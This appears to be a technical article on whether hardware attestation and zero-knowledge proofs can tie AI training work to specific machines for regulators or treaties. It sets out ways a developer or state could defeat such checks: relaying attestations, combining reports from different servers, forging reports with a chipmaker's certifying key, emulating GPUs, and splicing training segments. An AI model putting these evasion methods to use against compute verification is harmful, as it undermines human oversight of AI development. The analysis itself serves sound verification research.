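# Hardware attestation for AI training: can a proof of computation be tied to the machine that ran it?

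## What has to be proved about a training node

In hardware attestation, a computer chip signs a statement that identifies the chip, the firmware it runs and the software it has loaded. Cloud customers use it to check a rented machine before they send it confidential data. Researchers in AI governance hope to use the same signatures to check a developer's account of a training run. Cryptography can also be used to prove that a computation followed stated rules. A chip's signature identifies the chip and its software, but not the computation it performed. A proof of correct computation is valid whichever chip did the work, so the two together do not yet tie a computation to a particular machine.

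One claim that would need both is that GPU number 7,003 computed its share of step 41,200 of this training run. The prover, usually the developer, makes the claim, and the verifier checks it.

Regulators are the most obvious verifiers. The European Union's AI Act sets a threshold of about 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP, single arithmetic operations) for general-purpose models with systemic risk, and a US executive order used 10²⁶ until it was revoked in 2025. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) points out that both regimes relied on developers' own reports. The identity of the machines matters because total compute depends on how many machines ran and for how long. A regulator could check the arithmetic of every declared step and still get the total wrong if one machine had attested to the work of two.

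The Oxford report *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) argues that the political feasibility of an AI agreement can depend on whether states can tell if the others are complying. Under a treaty, the prover is a state with its own engineers and physical possession of the hardware. A buyer of outsourced training faces a less formidable opponent, a seller who might skip steps, substitute cheaper machines or move the job to a building the contract rules out.

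### A node and a step

A training node is one server in a cluster. It has an ordinary processor (the CPU host), several GPUs (commonly eight) that do nearly all the arithmetic, and network cards that connect it to the other servers. According to figures that Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite, Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 GPUs, using about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. At eight GPUs per server, that is 2,048 nodes.

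In each training step, the nodes read a batch of text. Their GPUs run it through the model's layers and compare the model's predictions with the actual text, then work backwards through the layers to calculate how much each weight (an adjustable number in the model) contributed to the error. The GPUs pool these results, called gradients, and an optimiser uses them to adjust the weights slightly. The next step starts from the adjusted weights.

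The claim above is about a share of a step because no single GPU computes a whole step of a model this size, and the weights after the step depend on all 16,384 GPUs. GPUs in the same server exchange data over internal links, so some of the traffic that would show which GPU did what never reaches the network.

### Hashes, signatures, Merkle roots and nonces

A hash function turns data of any length into a short string of fixed length, and changing one byte of the data changes the string. With a good hash function, nobody can feasibly find two inputs that give the same string, so a developer who publishes a hash has committed to the underlying data without revealing it. The holder of a secret key can produce a digital signature that anyone with the matching public key can check. To establish whose public key it is, the verifier uses a certificate chain. The chipmaker's root key signs an intermediate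 key, the intermediate key signs each chip's public key, and the chip signs its own statements. A verifier with a trustworthy copy of the root key can check each of these signatures.

The verifier sends a nonce, a fresh random number, with each question, and the chip signs it together with the answer so that an old answer cannot be reused. *RFC 9334*, the Internet Engineering Task Force's reference architecture for attestation (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, 2023), notes that a correct nonce shows only that the signature is recent. The signed values may be older, for instance from when the machine started up.

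A Merkle root is a single hash that represents a large collection. The prover hashes every item, then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until one hash remains. To show later that an item belongs to the collection, the prover supplies the item and one neighbouring hash per level, about 20 hashes for a million items.

*SciCheck* (2026), a framework for checking deep-learning runs, uses Merkle roots for spot-checks. The trainer divides the run into segments of a few steps each and saves each segment's starting state, list of batches and final weights. At the end of each epoch, the trainer hashes these checkpoints into a Merkle tree and records the root on a public ledger. After the root is recorded, a random draw picks the segments that the verifier will re-run, so the trainer cannot know in advance which ones will be checked. If a fraction *f* of the segments is false, *k* draws miss all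 of them with a probability of roughly (1 − *f*)ᵏ. With 5% false and 90 draws, that is about 1%. A single false segment among thousands would usually go undetected. The verifier re-runs the segments on a different machine, so a match cannot show whose GPUs did the original work.

### One attestation from start to finish

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of a processor that isolates code and data from the machine's operator and can report what was loaded into it. Many current TEEs protect a whole virtual machine, which is then called a confidential virtual machine. *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) describes one such design in enough detail to follow an attestation from start to finish. Other makers' designs differ mostly in names and firmware details.

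The work starts before the verifier asks anything. Someone has to build the approved software and compute its expected measurement, the hash that the chip should report. The build must be reproducible to the byte, since even a timestamp left in a file would change the result. When the virtual machine launches, a small security processor on the chip computes the actual measurement, one page of memory at a time:

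new digest = SHA-384(old digest, hash of the page's contents, address, page type, permissions)

SHA-384 is a standard hash function. Each digest depends on the one before, so loading the same pages in a different order gives a different final value.

The verifier sends a nonce. Software in the virtual machine puts the nonce into a 64-byte field of a request and passes the request to the security processor over an encrypted channel. The security processor adds the measurement, the firmware versions, the launch settings and usually a chip identifier, then signs everything with a device key. It derives this key from secrets that the factory fused into the silicon. The signed attestation report is about one kilobyte.

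The verifier fetches the chip's certificates, follows the chain up to a stored copy of AMD's root key, checks that AMD has not revoked the chip's certificate and verifies the report's signature. These steps establish only that a genuine AMD chip signed the report. The verifier then uses the report's contents to check that the measurement matches the expected one, debugging is off, the firmware is recent enough and the 64-byte field contains the nonce. If all of this holds, the verifier accepts the report.

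An accepted attestation report shows that a genuine chip, with known firmware, launched a known set of bytes and answered after the nonce was sent. Asad and colleagues stress that a measurement identifies software but does not guarantee its behaviour. The measurement also leaves out anything the machine loads after startup from a disk or the network, which could easily include the training script.

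The GPUs are a further difficulty because this design trusts the CPU chip but not the devices attached to it. Nvidia's data-centre GPUs have their own device keys and sign separate reports, but most TEEs in use are CPU-based. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) describes full-scale training inside such a TEE as often impractical. Its design runs the heavy gradient computation on an untrusted GPU and recomputes samples of the results inside the TEE.

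### Two machines and one report

Suppose the prover owns two machines. Machine A is node 17 of the declared cluster and runs whatever the prover likes. Machine B is in another building, is genuine, and runs the approved software. The verifier sends node 17 a nonce. Node 17 forwards it to B, B produces a report, and node 17 returns that report to the verifier. The certificates and signature are valid, the measurement matches, and the nonce is fresh, so the verifier accepts the report even though it contains no information about node 17.

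*Bootstrapping Trust in a "Trusted" Platform* (Parno, 2008) gave an early description of this relay attack and called it the cuckoo attack. In its example, a person uses a PC with a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a cheap security chip that signs records of the software a computer has loaded. Malware on the PC passes the person's questions to a TPM in a machine that the attacker holds. The maker's certificate does not reveal the substitution, because it guarantees only that the signing key belongs to some TPM. The paper models the situation in predicate logic and derives the contradiction that the PC is both trusted and untrusted. The contradiction depends on the axiom that a computer's own account of which TPM it contains is true, which the user has no good reason to accept but cannot do without.

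Cutting the network connection does not prevent this attack, because an attacker who physically has the second machine can extract its key beforehand and give the malware a copy. Timing the answers did not work either. TPMs of the day took half a second or more to sign, and light can circle the earth about four times while an average TPM signs, so the delay from relaying a request to another machine would be hard to detect. Parno saw two ways to establish which chip is in the machine. One was a hardwired channel to the chip, and the other was a statement from a trusted person. Neither was fully satisfactory on 2008 hardware.

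A training cluster is a harder case than the PC. Parno could assume that the user, or someone the user trusts, vouches for the computer's physical safety. In a training cluster, the prover owns both machines and needs no malware.

The attestation report contains a chip identifier, which the verifier can compare with the identifier on file for node 17. This works if the file is correct, but the file is a trusted person's statement in Parno's sense, because someone must have looked inside node 17, written the number down and made sure that nobody swapped the chip afterwards. Some cloud providers also prefer not to expose individual chips, and AMD offers them an alternative signing key whose certificate omits the identifier. Birkholz and colleagues illustrate the general problem with a company that wants only its own laptops on its network. A maker's certificate cannot distinguish those laptops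 from every other healthy laptop of the same make.

Another reply is to bind the report to the connection by having the virtual machine put the hash of its own public key into the 64-byte field. The verifier's messages can then be read only inside B. This may be enough for a customer with secrets to protect, but a verifier who asked about node 17 still can't tell whether the report came from that node.

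Researchers were still working on relays in late 2026. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) observes that a valid identity and a valid attestation are not enough if they belong to different endpoints. In *PRA-TLS* (2026), two protected programs each derive a key from the machine they run on, and one of them encrypts the verifier's nonce for the other. If they run on different machines, the keys differ and decryption fails. Successful decryption therefore shows that both programs share a machine, but not which machine it is.

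### The six links

Even a perfect defence against relays would leave the claim about GPU 7,003 unproved. Six links have to hold together.

1. Key to chip: the device key exists in one chip and nowhere else. This fails if the maker certifies a false key or someone extracts a real one, as researchers did by software alone on one generation of AMD server chips, according to Asad and colleagues.
2. Chip to software: the measurement covers everything that determines what the machine does. This fails if a setting or a later download changes the machine's behaviour and leaves the measurement as it was, which Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, considers perhaps the likeliest failure of all.
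3. Software to training step: the recorded inputs and outputs of the step came from that software on that chip. This fails if the approved software sits idle while other machines compute the step, and the prover attaches their correct Merkle root to the idle machine's report.
4. The node's parts to one another: the CPU, GPUs and network cards that signed the reports are in the same server. This fails if the prover combines the CPU report of one server with the GPU reports of another.
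5. Node to place and custodian: the node stands where the prover says, and someone whom the verifier trusts protects it from tampering. This fails if the holder of the machine can open it and tap the memory bus, an attack outside what AMD's design promises to resist, and one reason for custody endorsements, signed statements of who physically holds a machine.
6. Declared work to all work done: the declared work is everything that the hardware did, a property known as completeness. This fails if, for example, the operator starts a second virtual machine next to the attested one and declares only the first.

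The third link should connect the two tools introduced at the beginning. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) observes that existing checks on remote GPU work test whether the results are correct but do not tie them to a physical accelerator. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose a zero-knowledge proof of training, which reveals nothing beyond the truth of the statement being proved, but it does not identify the machine either. Worse, they note, if every commitment comes from the trainer, the commitments could agree with one another and still describe a computation that never took place. Their design therefore also has an outside witness record traffic between the nodes.

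Completeness differs from the other requirements because it means proving that no undeclared work took place. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes the usual approach, compute accounting, in which a developer who wants to prove that no run exceeded a threshold accounts for every workload and shows that the total adds up to the capacity of the data centres. The margin for error is small. Gloria Z gives the example of a site with 10,000 GPUs, each doing 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, where 1% of the capacity goes undeclared. That 1% would reach 10²⁴ FLOP, the strict threshold in a treaty proposal from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, in about 100 days.

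Honest declarations of compute can be off by far more than 1%. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the example of a run declared at 10²⁵ FLOP in which the chips performed 1.5 × 10²⁵ because they recomputed intermediate results to save memory. Unless the verifier can account for the extra work, a hidden run could fit within the difference.

Not every verifier needs all six links. A buyer of outsourced training can ignore what the seller's machines outside the contract do. A regulator with a compute threshold has to account for those machines too, as does a party to a treaty. The treaty party also has to consider that the prover can open its own machines and may have influence over the chipmaker.

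## Nvidia's GPU attestation: a signed identity and what it covers

A verifier who wants to know which machine computed a training step needs evidence from the GPUs as well as the CPU. Nvidia's data-centre GPUs can supply some of this evidence, starting with the Hopper generation (which includes the H100) and continuing with Blackwell (the B200 and B300) and the new Rubin generation. Nvidia calls the feature confidential computing and markets it to companies that rent GPUs and do not want the cloud provider to see their data or model weights.

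When a customer rents a GPU for confidential computing, the customer is the verifier. The customer chooses the software that runs in the confidential virtual machine, and only needs to check that the GPU is genuine and inaccessible to the provider. When a regulator checks a training run, the developer being checked controls the virtual machine and may also own the building that houses the GPU. The regulator needs to find out what the GPU did, but Nvidia designed its attestation for customers who already know that.

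### From the fused key to the signed report

Nvidia has published little about how the feature works inside the chip. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (Gu, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs much of it from patents, talks, the open-source part of Nvidia's driver and experiments on a server with eight H100s. Some details remain uncertain, such as which security processor on the GPU produces the attestation report. Nvidia's patents and one of its talks differ on this, but the answer makes no difference to a verifier.

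At the factory, Nvidia burns a unique secret key into fuses on each chip and issues a certificate for the matching public key. Only a security processor inside the GPU can read the secret key. When the GPU powers up, several small processors start one after another, and each checks the signature on the next one's firmware before that firmware runs. This procedure, called secure boot, blocks firmware that Nvidia did not sign. But it still accepts old signed versions with known security holes, and it does not stop someone with access to the host from changing the GPU's settings. The GPU therefore also records measurements of its firmware and settings for a verifier to check.

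The GPU derives a second key pair, the attestation key, from measurements taken during start-up. The fused device key signs the certificate for the attestation key, and the attestation key signs the reports.

The GPU then has to connect to the confidential virtual machine. Data between the CPU and the GPU travels over PCIe, the server's internal expansion bus, which an attacker with physical access to the machine can tap. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, a company white paper (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025), describes how the driver in the virtual machine and the firmware on the GPU protect this data. They use a Diffie–Hellman exchange to create a shared secret over a line that others can read. The exchange follows SPDM, an industry standard for authentication between hardware components. On the H100, 44 keys come from that secret, for different channels and directions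 of traffic. The keys disappear when the virtual machine shuts down or the GPU resets.

The GPU cannot read the virtual machine's private memory directly, so the driver encrypts the data and places it in an ordinary shared buffer. The GPU then copies the data into a protected region of its own memory and decrypts it there. A firewall on the GPU blocks the host from accessing that region and most of the GPU's control registers. Gu and colleagues tested the firewall by reading all 4.2 million register positions on two H100s. About 8% returned a value in normal mode, but only 1,042, or about 0.02%, did in confidential mode. Nvidia does not document what those registers are for. The data is unencrypted in the GPU's memory because Nvidia considers it impractical for an attacker to open the chip package and probe the connections.

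To get a report, the verifier sends a nonce, which the driver passes to the GPU. The signed reply contains 64 measurement records, each with the hash of a component such as a piece of firmware or a configuration setting. The reply also identifies the driver and firmware versions. The verifier then checks the reply.

1. The verifier assembles a chain of five certificates. The GPU supplies the certificates for its attestation key and device key, and the driver supplies the three above them, up to Nvidia's root. The verifier replaces the supplied root with a stored copy, because a tampered driver could have provided a false one.
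2. The verifier asks an online Nvidia service whether Nvidia has revoked any of these certificates.
3. The verifier checks the signature on the report and compares the nonce.
4. The verifier downloads Nvidia's signed lists of reference values for the driver and firmware versions in the report, checks the signatures on those lists, and compares the values with the GPU's measurements. A mismatch means that the GPU is not in an expected state.

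If everything matches, the user of the virtual machine can switch the GPU to a "ready" state, which allows programs to run on it. *Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI* (2025), a test of H100s on Google Cloud by the security company CENSUS, notes that the report does not include this state. A remote verifier therefore cannot tell from the report whether the GPU later ran anything.

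### Firmware and settings, but no training

Nvidia's *GPU Claims*, the reference for its verification software, lists everything a successful check establishes. Version 3.0 has 31 entries per GPU. More than half are about the check, such as whether a certificate was valid or whether the software found the right reference file. The entries about the GPU give its model, unique identifier, and driver and firmware versions, and state whether secure boot was on, whether debugging was off, and whether the measurements matched the reference values.

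No entry in the report covers the programs that ran on the GPU, the data or weights they read, or the number of operations they performed. If one GPU has spent a month training a model and another with the same firmware and settings has sat idle, their reports will differ only in the identifiers, the keys and the nonce. The report can support the claim that GPU 7,003 exists and is in good order, but it provides no evidence about step 41,200.

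Nvidia describes attestation as typically happening once, at start-up. A verifier could request a new report every hour of a training run, but this would not help much because each report would contain the same firmware hashes, signed together with a new nonce.

The report also leaves out the driver, although the reference values include a file for it. In *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a thread on Nvidia's developer forum, a user reported that the GPU still passed attestation after they compiled and loaded a modified driver. The reply explained that the "driver" measurements cover the firmware that the driver loads onto the GPU, not the driver itself, which runs on the CPU.

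This is a serious omission for a verifier, because training programs reach the GPU through the driver and the driver holds the session keys. CENSUS points out that a malicious driver could tamper with the session while the GPU's report remained valid. Evidence about the driver has to come from the CPU's attestation, which can cover the driver only if the approved disk image contains it and the virtual machine enforces the image's integrity. The virtual machine can do this with something like dm-verity, a Linux feature that checks each block of a disk against a hash tree as the machine reads it. The same method can cover a training script, if the developer is willing to finalize it in advance. This would show that the script was on the machine, but not that a particular training step ran.

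The verifier also has to take some of the expected values on trust. CENSUS rebuilt one of Intel's attestation components from source code and got the published hash. It could not do this for the Intel module that isolates confidential virtual machines, because no official tools for it existed at the time, or for Google's virtual firmware, because Google had not released the source code. Nvidia's GPU firmware is also closed. In these cases, a matching measurement shows that the machine runs what the vendor released, but an outsider cannot independently establish what that software does.

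*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) lists counters on the H100 for floating-point operations, instructions, memory accesses and power use, which a regulator might adapt to measure training compute. Nvidia switches its performance counters off in full confidential mode because the readings could reveal what a customer is running. A development mode leaves them on, but it is meant for tuning software, and CENSUS's test procedure checked that the GPU was not in it. A verifier therefore cannot currently get both strong isolation and a measure of how much work the GPU did from this product. Even if the counters were available, Ansari considers them weak evidence against a determined cheat, because their designers built them for debugging and made them accessible through firmware.

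### Two chips, two signatures

A node with eight GPUs has at least nine chips that each sign their own attestation reports. The CPU's certificates lead back to AMD or Intel, and the GPUs' lead back to Nvidia. No entry in Nvidia's list identifies the CPU or the virtual machine using the GPU.

This allows a variant of the relay attack. The prover can answer a question about node 17 with a CPU report from one server and GPU reports from another, all genuine and fresh, while the GPUs actually in node 17 do something else. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) describes attacks of this general kind, which combine valid attestations from several machines to give false evidence of trusted execution.

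The encrypted session does connect a virtual machine to a particular GPU, because only those two hold the session keys. But an outside verifier receives two reports, and unless the virtual machine's software adds something, neither contains any trace of the session. To close the gap, the virtual machine has to put evidence of the GPU into something that the CPU signs. The 64-byte field that carries the nonce is the obvious place. The software could, for example, fill it with

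SHA-512(verifier's nonce, GPU certificates, GPU reports, hash of the session handshake)

which is exactly 64 bytes long. The verifier would receive the same items separately, recompute the hash and compare it with the one in the CPU's report.

The hash alone would prove little, because a GPU signs whatever nonce its driver passes on and a CPU signs whatever 64 bytes the virtual machine supplies. A prover with altered software could therefore put the hash of any GPU's report into the field. To prevent this, the CPU's measurement must cover the driver and the program that collects the reports, and that program must check that the GPU that signed is the one at the other end of the session. Even then, the reports show only that the virtual machine exchanged data with that GPU, not that the two are in the same server.

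CENSUS had to build such a connection by hand in April 2025, because Intel's combined check of CPU and GPU did not yet work on Google Cloud. A program in the virtual machine created a new key and placed the hash of the key's certificate in the CPU's report, together with the client's nonce. The client then received the GPU's attestation result over a connection secured with that key. This established that the result came from the attested virtual machine, but the client still had to rely on the program to query its own GPU, and the program chose the GPU's nonce. Gloria Z describes a related design from Tinfoil, a company that offers private AI inference. A start-up program included in the CPU's measurement fetches the GPUs' attestations and adds the outcome to the report that the CPU signs.

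Companies now offer combined checks as ordinary products. Intel (2026) has a single workflow for attesting a confidential virtual machine and its Nvidia GPUs, which can be one or more H100s or B200s. Nvidia's own verification service accepts CPU and GPU evidence as one bundle, and Google Cloud has a data format for attestations from eight-GPU servers. These services save the customer work, but a service can find two reports genuine without establishing that they belong together. A verifier would need to know how each provider links the reports and what software the provider relies on to do so. IETF's *TDX+C-GPU EAR profile* (2026), a specification still in draft in July 2026, covers Intel-based virtual machines with Nvidia GPUs in Microsoft's Azure cloud. It is for customers who need to verify that the parts are "cryptographically bound" before they release any secrets.

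Newer hardware could do part of the driver's job. Under a protocol called TDISP, a trusted component on the CPU side authenticates the GPU and checks its measurements before the virtual machine admits it, and encryption hardware at both ends protects the PCIe link. The CPU, the GPU and any PCIe switch between them must all support this. In August 2025, Nertney and Mandakolathur still described TDISP as a future option for Blackwell. According to Gu and colleagues, the virtual machine receives the evidence about the GPU and makes the final decision. A remote verifier would benefit only if the CPU's signed report also included that evidence.

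### Eight GPUs, a rack and a cluster

Whether this applies to frontier training depends on how many GPUs one protected environment can hold. By August 2025, Nvidia's release notes listed an eight-GPU mode for Hopper (Nvidia, 2025). Ansari, relying on an earlier report by Petrie and colleagues, writes that GPU confidential computing does not yet support workloads on several GPUs, which was already out of date when the paper appeared in April 2026. Ansari concludes that the technology suits small single-GPU checks better than full training runs.

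| Generation | GPUs in one protected environment | Traffic between GPUs | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (H100, H200) | One, or eight with four switches | Plain text in the eight-GPU mode | Eight-GPU mode in release notes by August 2025 |
| Blackwell (B200, B300) | Up to eight | Encrypted | B200 limited to one GPU in August 2025, eight supported since |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | A rack of 72 | Encrypted | Announced in January 2026 for the second half of the year |

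Hopper's eight-GPU mode, called Protected PCIe, gives all eight GPUs and the four switches between them to one confidential virtual machine. The GPUs exchange data over NVLink, Nvidia's fast link between GPUs. Encrypting that traffic on Hopper would mean sending it through each GPU's copy engine, which adds delay, so Nvidia chose to treat NVLink as trusted in this mode and send the data unencrypted. A reply in *Security issues in Protected PCIe mode*, another thread on Nvidia's forum, confirms that a physical attacker could compromise this traffic, but adds that equipment for decoding NVLink may be hard to obtain. That difficulty is much more reassuring to a cloud customer worried about a rogue technician than to a treaty verifier, because a state that owns the servers has time and engineers, and could try to alter the gradients passing between two attested GPUs.

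Protected PCIe improves the evidence about which parts belong together. According to Nvidia's *Hopper Multi-GPU (PPCIE) Attestation Example*, the check covers the switches as well as the GPUs, and tests whether the connections between them match the expected layout. Nvidia's list of claims also has an optional entry for each GPU's physical interfaces to the switches. A prover who combined GPU reports from several servers should therefore have trouble producing a consistent layout. The layout does not include the CPU, so the check still does not tie the GPUs to a particular CPU.

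Blackwell has hardware on its NVLink connections that can encrypt traffic at close to the full speed of the link. Software support came later than the chips. The August 2025 white paper describes an eight-GPU Blackwell mode with encrypted NVLink, but the release notes from the same month list the B200 for single-GPU use only. In *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, a forum user later confirmed that eight B200s were working together with full NVLink encryption. Nvidia's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* now lists both the B200 and the B300 as supporting up to eight GPUs.

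Vera Rubin NVL72 is a rack that works as one large system. CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72 server* (2026) reported that Nvidia announced confidential computing for the whole rack in January 2026, and Tech Edition reports that the system has since entered production. Encryption covers the high-speed links inside the rack. Attestation at this scale is less settled. The programme for June's Confidential Computing Summit (2026) included a talk on Nvidia's plans, which listed among the challenges attesting dozens of GPUs, CPUs and switches as a single trusted system.

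Confidential computing appears to reduce performance only modestly, at least for inference. Nvidia ran a 397-billion-parameter language model on B300s with confidential computing on and off, using two input lengths and between 4 and 256 simultaneous requests. Throughput fell by 1.0% to 7.5% across the 14 settings, and by about 3.9% on average. The post advertises 98% of normal performance, which is near the favourable end of its results. Most of the loss came from added overhead in launching work on the GPU and moving data between the CPU and the GPU. Launch overhead matters less for larger units of work, so training might lose less performance because it processes large batches. But servers training a model together must also exchange large volumes of gradients, which this benchmark did not measure.

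A cluster the size of the one Meta used to train Llama 3.1 405B would produce 2,048 CPU reports, 16,384 GPU reports and 8,192 switch reports in Hopper's eight-GPU mode. A verifier's software could easily process them all, but every report could be valid without showing that the nodes had worked on the same training run. The confidential virtual machine ends at the edge of its server, and software has to encrypt any data sent to another server. Nvidia's recent network cards can also attest to their identity and firmware, as Nvidia's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* describes. Like the GPU reports, these attestations cover the state of the device and contain no record of the traffic that passed through it.

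### Who can certify a key

If someone extracts a GPU's device key, a signature made with that key no longer proves that a report came from that GPU. Nvidia's white paper excludes sophisticated physical attacks from those the product is meant to resist. Georgia Tech's *New Physical Attacks are Quickly Diluting Secure Enclave Defenses* (2025) reports on attacks that cast doubt on the trusted execution environments of Nvidia, AMD and Intel. Gloria Z points out that anyone who can certify a hardware key could in principle produce valid reports with any measurements they liked, without using a chip at all.

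Someone with access to Nvidia's certifying key could forge an attestation for a GPU that does not exist, roughly as follows. They would generate a device key on an ordinary computer, sign a certificate for it, and use the device key to certify an attestation key in the usual way. They would then take the expected measurements from Nvidia's reference lists, add the verifier's nonce and sign the result. The verifier would accept it because the certificates lead to Nvidia's real root, none of them has been revoked, and the measurements match.

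A prover could use such an imaginary GPU in place of a real one in the declared cluster, leaving the real one free for a hidden run. A binding between the CPU and the GPU might not prevent this, because the host controls which devices a virtual machine can see. The host could present a software imitation of a GPU, which could complete the session handshake with a certified key. The virtual machine would then sign a correct statement that it was connected to this device. The imitation would be far too slow to do a GPU's share of the training, but the attestation report does not record speed or work done.

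Intel's CPUs have a similar problem. CENSUS found that Intel's certification service can derive the private key that each processor uses to certify its attestation key. Intel could therefore re-sign an altered report, and the certificate chain would still be valid. CENSUS considers this unlikely, which is surely right when the customer is a company renting servers, since Intel would risk its whole business to deceive one customer. The risk is higher under a treaty, because the prover may be the state whose laws the chipmaker must obey.

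Attestation depends especially on Nvidia, which fuses the keys into the GPUs, certifies them, writes the firmware, publishes the reference values and runs the revocation service. Nvidia says its attestation service also collects the unique identity and IP address of each GPU it checks. Those records might reveal a cloned identity being used from two places, but Nvidia would hold them.

A verifier can reduce this dependence by keeping an independent register of chips from the factory onwards and inspecting a sample of machines to confirm that they contain the listed GPUs. Gloria Z suggests involving more keys, so that a forger would need help from several parties. Requiring signatures from both the CPU's maker and the GPU's maker might help, but AMD, Intel and Nvidia are all American, and Gloria Z doubts that states would accept a system that relied entirely on vendors from one country. The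 other suggestion is to derive a chip's identity from physical variations in its silicon (a physically unclonable function) instead of from a key that the maker assigns.

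## The 2026 zero-knowledge proposal: a proof of training that names no machine

Nvidia's attestation identifies a GPU but contains no evidence about the training that GPU did. In June 2026, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues proposed using cryptography to produce that evidence. A developer would commit to the rules of a training run in advance and later prove that sampled steps followed them, without revealing the model or the data. Nobody has built the system, and the team estimates that a deployable proof of concept would take about 36 months.

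The design covers the pre-training of dense models, which use all their weights on every piece of text. It does not yet cover mixture-of-experts models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, which use only a fraction of their weights at a time. It also leaves out reinforcement learning after pre-training and runs spread over several data centres.

### Replay before zero-knowledge proofs

Checking a sample of a training run is an older idea. Jia and colleagues proposed proof-of-learning in 2021 as a way to settle who had trained a model. As in *SciCheck*, the verifier re-runs some of the segments between saved checkpoints, here *k* steps apart, and accepts a segment if

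‖W(i+k) − W′(i+k)‖ < ε

where W is the saved checkpoint, W′ is the verifier's own result and ε is a small tolerance. The tolerance is necessary because the same training steps, run twice on GPUs, usually give slightly different weights.

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, adapted this method to regulation and treaties. Each chip's firmware would interrupt the chip's work at random moments, about once every ten days, and hash the part of the model's weights then in memory. The chip would store the hash or sign it with its private key. An inspector would later check the serial number of a randomly chosen chip, look for signs of tampering and read the hashes. The developer would then have to produce a training record that led to those weights. Shavit estimated that about 232 inspectors would have a 90% chance of catching a run of 10²⁵ FLOP anywhere among ten million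 chips within 30 days of its completion.

Unlike the 2026 proposal, Shavit's scheme ties a training record to an identified chip. The link is slightly uncertain, because a hash of a chip's memory shows which weights the chip held, but the chip could have received them from another machine. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates this kind of logging as moderately feasible, within one to five years.

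The replay was the weaker part. Shavit needed a way to show that a training record was the original, even if the developer was willing to spend more on a forgery than on the run itself, but left this to future work. Researchers had already published attacks on proof-of-learning by then. According to *PoLO* (2025), the known attacks exploit features such as the distance check between checkpoints and the verifier's replaying only some steps. A developer can also splice together segments of different runs. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) points out that a splice leaves a discrepancy only at the join, which random sampling would probably miss, and recommends testing every segment with methods that need little computation instead. *SciCheck*, a recent descendant of proof-of-learning, measures the replay error relative to how far the weights moved during the segment, which makes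 the check stricter where they moved little.

### The commitment and the genesis proof

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues require an exact match instead of a tolerance, and a proof instead of a replay by the verifier. Before training, the developer publishes

commitment = H(H(specification), Merkle root of the dataset, Merkle root of the initial weights)

where H is a hash function. The specification is a machine-readable description of one complete training step. It lists the operations in every layer, the number formats, the order in which the GPUs add numbers, the way they exchange data and the seed for shuffling the dataset. The verifier sees only its hash, so the model's architecture stays secret. The specification also has a field for the hardware, but this holds a type of GPU, such as the H100, and no serial number or key.

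The commitment by itself is only a statement of intent, so the developer connects it to a real computation by producing a genesis proof before the main run begins.

1. The verifier picks random positions in the committed dataset.
2. The developer builds a batch from the items at those positions and trains for one step from the initial weights.
3. The developer proves that those items were in the dataset at those positions and that the step followed the specification.
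4. The Merkle root of the resulting weights becomes the first link in a public chain.

The verifier picks the positions after the developer has published the commitment, so the developer cannot compute the step in advance.

### The chain and the challenges

During training, the GPUs hash six tensors (large arrays of numbers) in each layer at every step, including the layer's input and output. For a model like Llama 3.1 405B, with 126 layers, this comes to about 35 gigabytes of data per step. The developer publishes the Merkle roots and links each step to the one before:

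link(t) = H(link(t−1), commitment to the weights after step t, network tag for step t, t)

The network tag is a keyed hash of the traffic between nodes. A network anchor, which is either a tap or an attested network card, records the tag as an outside witness.

When training ends, the verifier signs the last link, which freezes the chain. The verifier then reveals a random seed that it committed to before training. The seed determines which steps, layers and individual numbers the developer must prove. A developer who knew the seed earlier could cheat on the parts it didn't select.

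To answer a challenge, the developer loads the saved weights, re-runs the step on ordinary GPUs and passes the results to a zero-knowledge virtual machine, which is software that runs a program and produces a proof that the program ran correctly. In this case, the program checks that the numbers it receives belong to the published Merkle roots, then recomputes a random selection of them rather than repeating the whole training step.

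Checking only a selection of the results keeps the proof small enough to be practical. A proof's size is measured in constraints, the equations that the computation has to satisfy, and one multiplication and addition on a GPU takes about 90 of them. A typical matrix multiplication in Llama 3.1 405B produces 2,048 × 16,384 numbers, each the sum of 16,384 products. Checking 4,605 of these numbers takes about 7 × 10⁹ constraints, compared with about 5 × 10¹³ for all of them.

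Freivalds' algorithm, a well-known shortcut, does not work here. It tests whether C is the product of A and B by choosing a random vector r and comparing A(Br) with Cr. GPUs round after each addition, and the two sides add numbers in different orders, so they can differ even when C is exactly what the GPU should have produced.

The figure of 4,605 comes from a target for the error probability. By the same arithmetic as for spot-checks of whole segments, if 1% of the numbers in a tensor are wrong, the chance that every draw misses them is

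0.99⁴⁶⁰⁵ ≈ 10⁻²⁰

This figure applies only to a single tensor in which at least 1% of the values are wrong. If just 0.1% are wrong, all 4,605 draws miss the errors about 1% of the time. Attention outputs get fewer draws (500) because each one takes a lot of computation to check. If 1% of those outputs are wrong, all 500 draws miss the errors about 0.7% of the time.

The verifier also catches a false step only if it samples that step. If 1% of the steps are false, a random sample of 1,000 misses them all with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 4 × 10⁻⁵. If only one step in 100,000 is false, a sample of the same size finds it 1% of the time. A splice between two runs is a single false step, so the proposal still has this weakness of proof-of-learning.

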